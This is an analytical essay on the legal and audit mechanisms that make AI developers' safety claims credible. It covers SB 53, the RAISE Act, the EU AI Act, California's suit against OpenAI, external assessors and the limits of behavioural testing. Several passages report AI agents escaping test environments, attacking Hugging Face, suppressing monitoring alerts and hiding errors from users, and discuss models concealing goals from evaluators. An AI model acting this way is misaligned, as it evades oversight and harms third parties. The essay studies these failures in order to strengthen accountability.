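A hash or a proof can tie a developer to a safety statement, but a misleading statement has few consequences for the developer unless customers, courts or regulators impose them. Under ordinary consumer law, US states and the Federal Trade Commission can already sue any business that deceives the public, and a system card is a public statement. A few newer laws go further by requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety information and penalising false statements about it.

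### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, and reviews the evidence before release. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results and describes any part outsiders played, though the developer may do all the testing itself.

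SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework, which makes the company's policy enforceable. But the company still writes the framework, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise putting few numbers in it. The company can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The law bans developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Because both conditions must hold, a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe might still be liable if it had skipped an obvious test.

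The developer in the earlier example ran 20 batches of 60 attempts and published only the batch with no successes. Its report of 0 successes in 60 is true, but a court could well find it misleading because the developer knew of about 60 successes in the other batches. The law can therefore apply to selective reporting, but someone has to tell the attorney general about the other 19 batches. SB 53 makes that somewhat more likely by protecting safety staff from retaliation when they report violations.

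The ban covers only catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false claim about a chatbot's medical advice would normally fall outside it. A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison with EU law that found SB 53 has no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold.

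Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on false statements, although the law sets no penalty for them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill lost liability provisions before it became law, after lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

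### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Later amendments brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks but does not require anyone else to run the tests.

New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for making a false statement or failing to file a required report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

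### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the ISO/IEC model of a supplier's declaration, at least for systems it calls high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or judges whether someone should get a loan. For most of these systems, the supplier follows a procedure called internal control, in which it checks that its quality management and technical documentation meet the Act's requirements and that it designed and monitors the system as documented. No outside body takes part in this procedure. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and many products that contain AI, such as medical devices.

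The supplier then signs a declaration of conformity, much like the ISO/IEC one, and takes sole responsibility for it. The supplier must keep the declaration available to regulators for ten years after the system goes on the market. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. This partly solves the problem of an old certificate covering a changed product, though suppliers will have some room to argue about what counts as substantial.

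No supplier has to sign such a declaration yet. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The EU AI Act doesn't require a declaration of conformity for a frontier model merely because it is powerful. Its separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, its developer must test it with state-of-the-art methods, document the testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

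Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by release. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Mowshowitz wanted similar information from Anthropic when he asked which scores would have crossed the CB-2 threshold.

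Signatories also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 5% of the logs contain a grading mistake, five random logs have only about a 23% chance of including one, compared with 95% for 60 logs. The safeguard therefore depends largely on whether the AI Office uses its power to ask for more samples.

The public may learn much less than the AI Office, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI companies can sell the same model everywhere but provide full documentation only in Europe, since documents cost little compared with training. They also report the opposing view that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so they could become a worldwide baseline.

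Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, including for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Once the Commission has asked for information, a developer with a bad test result therefore can't avoid liability by staying silent.

### Twenty jurisdictions, few binding duties

Most other governments haven't gone this far. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 "AI middle powers", which they define as jurisdictions that influence how people use AI but have no frontier developer of their own. The sample includes the EU but not the United States or China.

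Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public body that evaluated models lacked the power to act on its findings.

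Self-testing is therefore the default in these places, since developers that test their models usually do so by choice and on their own terms. The survey counts provisions, which is a crude measure because one strong law can matter more than ten strategy documents. It is also a working paper, with data up to 30 July 2026.

The survey also found that prohibitions addressed what people do with an AI system almost four times as often as what the system can do. Schwab and colleagues conclude that "enforcement waits on harm". This seriously limits safety statements, which are meant to be useful before anyone gets hurt.

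### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The case tests whether a state can use general law to punish an AI developer for its statements about its safety practices. None of the allegations has been proved.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains the two claims:

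- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** A public nuisance affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

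The complaint's caption cites the laws behind these two claims but not SB 53. The state could still argue that OpenAI broke SB 53 and that this made its business practices "unlawful", but it isn't clear whether it makes that argument. SB 53 would fit this case poorly, because the Hugging Face attack apparently killed and injured nobody, and the state would have to connect OpenAI's statements to a risk of catastrophe. Under the unfair competition law, the state generally needs to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, and it doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone.

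The statements at issue are about how OpenAI ran its tests, rather than about how its models scored. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI gave three kinds of misleading assurance:

- OpenAI said that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.
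- OpenAI said that it tested models in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage. The state alleges that the company pressed ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and that it broke its own internal policies.
- OpenAI said that it monitored its models robustly. The state points out that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

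The complaint alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. The office's press release says "at least 80" times, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports that the figure exceeds OpenAI's public total but does not give that total.

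If both numbers are right and use the same definition, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, but the definitions may differ. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that breaks into a company's database could both count as a loss of control. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report most of the incidents, unless they hurt someone or met the law's test for deceptive models.

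The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, according to Xinhua. According to the complaint, OpenAI provided public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. NPR also reports an allegation that the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this would have made false statements harder to expose.

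*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as replying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI published after the attack, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

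The reply has some force against the nuisance claim, since a problem common to the whole industry may be harder to blame on one company's culture. It is weaker against the deception claim. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and didn't provide it, the promise was misleading regardless of what happened at Anthropic or Meta. OpenAI may instead argue that its statements were true when it made them, or too general for anyone to rely on.

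The case also shows how much a state's evidence depends on what outsiders can access. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal warnings. According to PPC Land, Florida could cite outsiders' tests as evidence that OpenAI's assurances about reliability were false, including a study that found problems in around 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. Outsiders could not run a similar test of OpenAI's internal oversight, so California had to rely on the company's disclosures, third-party reports and its own investigation.

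### Are the penalties large enough?

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $40 billion and could gain $100 million by releasing a model a month early on the strength of a false safety statement. The maximum penalties under these laws look very different to such a company:

| Law | Maximum penalty | How long the developer takes to earn it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes | In force |
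| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 13 to 39 minutes | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same for most breaches; 1% or €7.5 million for misleading authorities | 4 to 11 days | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
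| California's unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | Depends on the count | In force |

Under the deterrence condition from earlier, a single SB 53 penalty wouldn't deter this developer even if exposure were certain, because the gain from lying is 100 times the fine. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, so lying would be unprofitable if the chance of paying it exceeded about 8%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the chance of being fined would need to be higher.

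The penalty in the California case could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000. If it counted one for each of 100,000 Californians who received a misleading assurance, they would owe $500 million.

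The larger figure is plausible. In 2020 a California judge counted more than 275,000 deceptive communications by Johnson & Johnson about its pelvic mesh implants, under the unfair competition law and its companion false advertising law. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to about $344 million, which an appeals court later cut to $302 million. However, that case involved marketing for a medical product, and a court may be less willing to count every reader of a blog post about how OpenAI tests its models as a separate violation.

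California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return money it improperly obtained. The state is seeking a court order as well, which Engadget expects would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments (*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If that work delayed a major model by several months, it could cost OpenAI much more than the fines. The Associated Press counted at least eight other states already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, so the company has to consider the combined cost of many cases, including the effect on customers and investors.

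The chance of exposure is probably the weaker part of the deterrent. California learned of the 80-odd incidents by using its investigative powers, so a regulator can discover things that never appear in a system card. But it investigated only after Hugging Face had noticed an intruder. If a developer falsely reports that its model can't help make a weapon, there may be no victim to complain until the harm is enormous. In those cases, the law depends heavily on employees and on regulators who ask for records before an accident happens.

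### Could liability lead developers to publish less?

A developer that publishes an embarrassing finding may give its opponents evidence to use against it. The California complaint draws on OpenAI's own reports, according to NPR. The Associated Press gives two examples: OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise.

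The effect should depend on what a court punishes. The alleged deception is in OpenAI's broad assurances, and its incident reports help show that those assurances were false. A developer could therefore reduce its exposure by promising less while reporting as much as before. Readers would lose little if a phrase like "constant oversight" disappeared, but much more if developers also made their thresholds vaguer, because nobody can prove that a company misreported a threshold it never defined.

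Liability could also discourage developers from testing at all. The EU reduces this problem by requiring tests of models with systemic risk. SB 53 does so less directly, by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks under frameworks they write themselves.

So far, the threat of legal action hasn't stopped OpenAI from disclosing safety incidents. In August 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). OpenAI still disclosed six more incidents on 16 September and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It made more disclosures in October. This is weak evidence about developers in general, because OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and may have hoped that openness would bring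 leniency. If the state's account of the subpoenas is right, OpenAI also withheld the details that investigators most wanted.

Aviation offers one way to protect candid reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from US pilots and other aviation workers. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that promptly reports an escaped agent, while leaving the developer liable for lying about the escape or for any harm the escape caused. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but it doesn't protect the developer from penalties, and the exemption keeps the details from the public.

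Lawmakers could also require developers to report every loss of control, including those that hurt nobody. Companies that report candidly would then no longer look worse than those that say nothing. The public could compare OpenAI's total with its competitors', which would help test OpenAI's claim that the state has singled it out for an industry-wide problem.

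## What do outside assessors add?

A developer can report an escaped agent only if it notices the escape. Its reports can't include incidents its monitoring missed, so they can't show how well that monitoring works. To find out, an outside assessor has to test the monitoring system from within the company.

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each had one researcher working with OpenAI's internal code and documentation and talking to some of its technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents act unmonitored. OpenAI had publicly described its monitoring as robust, a statement California is now challenging in its suit.

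The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups couldn't disclose what it had removed. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the patches.

### The case against relying on publication

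Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't support trust in even the most candid frontier developers. They call for "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards.

Public information is expected to become less useful over time. Companies may use their most dangerous models only internally, or offer them only to selected customers. They may also publish less about their safeguards to avoid helping attackers. As more systems combine many models, the final output will reveal less about how it was produced. More capable models may also deceive evaluators or perform badly on purpose.

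Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which a true finding about one part of a company misleads people about the whole. This can happen in four ways:

- The assessor examines the flagship product, but the company also runs a riskier model internally.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a hidden prompt after the assessment.
- Each component is safe when tested separately, but an agent that combines them is not.
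- The public product is secure, but a thief can steal the model's weights and run it without any safeguards.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the first of these. The agents were in an internal evaluation, so even a flawless assessment of the models on sale would have missed the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model shortly before release have the same limitation. Apollo tests whether AI models deceive their developers, and it has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded work. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these tests examine the model rather than how the company runs it.

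A careful developer spends much more on precautions than a careless one that makes the same claims. If customers can't tell the two apart, the careful developer is at a competitive disadvantage.

The case that publication has limits is convincing, but it doesn't show that audits will do better. Readers of an audit must trust the auditor's summary of evidence they can't see. Brundage and colleagues' best support for audits is that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. METR, Apollo and Transluce each employ at least one of the paper's co-authors, and all three have since signed agreements with OpenAI.

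### Four levels of assurance

Readers learn little from an audit's conclusion unless they know what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | Feasible when, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
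| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, auditors send prompts to several versions of one system, read its reasoning and switch its safety filters on and off. They also see a few internal documents and talk to key staff. For everything else, they rely largely on what the company tells them. They could conclude, for example, that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They could easily miss an ability that takes great effort to bring out, and they wouldn't detect deliberate concealment.

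Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice here, and METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol closely fits that description. METR could query the final model and a version without trained refusals, read the raw reasoning, and see OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming (covert pursuit of its own goals) than the models Apollo compared it with, but this does not establish how risky those models were.

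AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They see samples of training and test logs, computing records, information about past incidents and the company's unredacted safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe). They interview staff across several departments, rerun some of the company's tests, and check that the audited model is the one in use. They could conclude that they had reproduced the company's results and that it had followed its release procedure. Such an audit should catch cherry-picked results and sloppy practice in the areas it samples. The auditors still assume that those areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

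At AAL-3, auditors can examine any model, process or decision, and they watch major training runs as they happen. Several audit firms take part for years, someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body can inspect the audit. The auditors could conclude that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. That conclusion would still depend on the monitoring tools working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

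At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat. They would combine tamper-evident logs and secure hardware with surprise inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and rewards for whistleblowers. They could then check whether the company had obeyed a restriction, even if it had tried hard to evade it. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control and suggest that a future agreement between the United States and China might need it.

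They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In their summary, they describe AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, although elsewhere they call AAL-3 very difficult and only AAL-4 infeasible. Money isn't the main obstacle at the lower levels, since $1 million is trivial for a leading developer.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the announcement at length.

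| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints from that run, records of what the model did, and monitoring records |
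| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals |

Of the outside assessors, Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The team can look only at agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI selects, though it may suggest names.

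Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. METR and Redwood were not free to give such explanations in the summer.

Another rule lets Apollo publish information it has learned only from talking to OpenAI employees if it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. This is a good use of self-attestation, because the company must either attest to a specific statement or let Apollo tell the public that it declined.

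The other agreements vary. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access, including information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will publish some findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the findings' "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, and if OpenAI controls it, ISO/IEC would count it as first-party assessment. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

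Apollo's project resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length and the records it covers. But an AAL-2 auditor looks broadly at company practices, while Apollo is limited to a narrow set of claims and a list of approved interviewees.

### Employee-level access, promised and delivered

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that it was still unclear who would fund these evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to.

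thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI must approve each member of the assessor's team. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral critic, but the complaint is about published terms that anyone can read.

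AI companies reasonably worry that assessors' staff could carry trade secrets to competitors. That justifies company laptops, confidentiality agreements and some redactions. It is a weaker reason for letting the company decide whom an assessor may interview, since a confidentiality agreement covers awkward answers as well as convenient ones.

Interviews also depend on employees feeling free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, assessors will find it harder to learn where practice departs from written policy, whatever the reason for the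 dismissals.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as a one-page document with no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but didn't sign.

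Each signatory agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method.

The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement:

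- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to apply. The statement says the controls will cover "critical areas". However, IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), relaying a report by the US outlet Semafor, says nobody has yet fully defined these areas. Six auditors could all report that the controls work, but each mean something different by that. A company could also meet the December deadline by hiring someone for a few weeks of AAL-1 testing.

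An audit law like Illinois's SB 315 can turn this kind of promise into a legal duty. How much that adds will depend on who picks the auditor and who sets the scope, because a company that controls both can comply by commissioning a narrow audit. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could set the common requirements that the accord lacks, but standards alone won't stop an auditor from being lenient. To address this, Brundage and colleagues want a body like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

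### Money, people and methods

Assessors that depend on the companies they assess have a reason to be lenient. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field lacks a viable business model. An assessor that refuses payment still has some reason to be lenient, because it needs companies to give it access for future assessments.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. Assessors could adopt this last rule now, without a new law or new funding. Readers would know that the assessor had asked, so they would hold secrecy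 against the company, as Grossman and Milgrom expected people to do with silence.

Few people are available to do this work. Apollo's project will take 24 person-months, if all six people work full-time, to examine one kind of misbehaviour at one company. Repeating it at each of the accord's six signatories would take 12 person-years in total, and biology, cybersecurity and the security of model weights would each need different experts. CNBC describes a handful of small evaluation groups, most of them non-profits.

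The methods are also immature, as evaluators admit. Alex Mallen told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about any setting other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a single model to a full system to many interacting agents adds sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. An assessor's independence removes a motive for misreading the results, but it doesn't improve the test.

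### Can any behavioural test show that something is absent?

Outside assessors also face a problem that Seth and Sankarapu raised in May 2026. A model that hides a dangerous goal can look the same as a model without one, no matter who runs the test.

Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access that a rule's evidence assumes and the access that independent verifiers have. Of the seven laws and policies they examine most closely, they rate California's SB 53 worst, and only Singapore's testing scheme gets a partly favourable rating. The SB 53 rating reflects how feasible it would be to verify the underlying safety claims, not whether developers can comply with the law. SB 53 doesn't ask developers to prove that a model has no hidden goals, and a company can comply by documenting its risk assessment truthfully.

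A small calculation shows how far their argument goes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and let *c* be the chance that such a model behaves well throughout the tests. Assume that a model without a hidden goal always passes. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden goal is

0.1*c* / (0.1*c* + 0.9)

If *c* is 1, the answer is still 10%, so the assessor has learned nothing from the tests. If *c* is 0.5, it falls to about 5%, and if *c* is 0.1, to about 1%. Behavioural tests therefore provide evidence if the model sometimes fails to conceal what it would do, though perhaps not enough evidence when the risk is catastrophic.

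Some failures in current models do come to light. UA.News reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. But nobody can estimate *c* from detected failures, since they would not include a perfectly hidden goal. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to become better at concealing their awareness of being tested, which would raise *c*.

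Seth and Sankarapu want assessors to add evidence from inside the model, such as probes of its internal activity, but the detection rates they cite may be less decisive in practice than they sound. If a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, its results depend on how common deception is. With one deceptive answer in 1,000, it would flag about 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones in every 100,000, so fewer than one flag in 11 would be right. A clean reading shows that deception is absent only if the probe would have recognised that kind of deception, so the original problem remains in a milder form.

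In one exercise, teams searched a model for a goal that its makers had planted. Teams with tools for studying the model's internals did materially better than a team without access to data. This supports giving assessors deeper access, but the data may have helped as much as the tools did.

A narrower version of the argument in the paper's abstract holds. An outside assessor who only sends prompts and reads answers can find dangerous behaviour or provide evidence that it is absent, but can't rule out a well-hidden goal. Adding more such assessors won't change that. Of the four organisations that signed with OpenAI, Goodfire is the one whose project centres on model internals, and it will report mainly to OpenAI.

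### One claim under four arrangements

A developer that reports 0 successes in 60 attempts at a dangerous task could face four kinds of scrutiny. It could only sign the statement. It could also accept spot checks, in which an outsider picks some of its claims at random and reruns those tests with the same tasks and harness. An assessor could review the developer's records, reading logs, lists of runs and internal messages without running any tests. Or an assessor could test the model independently, with new tasks, a new harness and the safeguards switched off.

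| What is wrong with the claim | Signature alone | Spot checks | Review of records | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer left out 19 other batches | Caught only if an employee speaks up | A rerun would probably contradict the claim | Caught, if the records are complete | Would probably contradict the claim, without showing why |
| The grader marked successes as failures | Caught only if the developer publishes logs | Caught only with a different grader | Caught, if the assessor regrades the logs | Would probably contradict the claim |
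| The harness was too weak | Missed | Missed, because the rerun uses it too | Caught if staff had tried a better one | Caught, if the assessor's harness is better |
| The model recognised the test | Missed | Missed | Perhaps caught, in the raw reasoning | Perhaps caught, with more realistic tasks |
| The product differs from the tested model | Missed | Caught only if the rerun uses the product | Perhaps caught, in release records | Caught only if the assessor also tests the product |

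Spot checks take little work, but a false claim can easily escape them. Suppose the developer makes 50 claims and the outsider picks five at random to check. The claim about the dangerous task has a 10% chance of being among them. If the true success rate is 5%, a rerun of 60 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. The overall chance of contradicting the claim is therefore 9.5%, just short of the 10% needed to deter a lie in the earlier example. A developer with five false claims runs a greater risk, because the outsider has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of them.

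Outside assessors can learn different things from running their own tests and from reviewing the developer's records. If an independent assessor gets three successes in 60 attempts, the public learns that the model can do the task, but the developer can still say that its own clean batch was luck. An assessor who reads the records would find that the developer ran 20 batches and saw about 60 successes, so it could no longer use that excuse. But if the developer never gave the model decent tools, the records may show only real failures, and only someone who tries harder will discover the ability.

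If there is only enough money for either independent testing or a review of the developer's records and interviews with its staff, testing should come first for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The review and interviews should come first when the claim is about the developer's own conduct, such as that it monitors its agents constantly or followed its release policy, because testing the model can't settle such claims.
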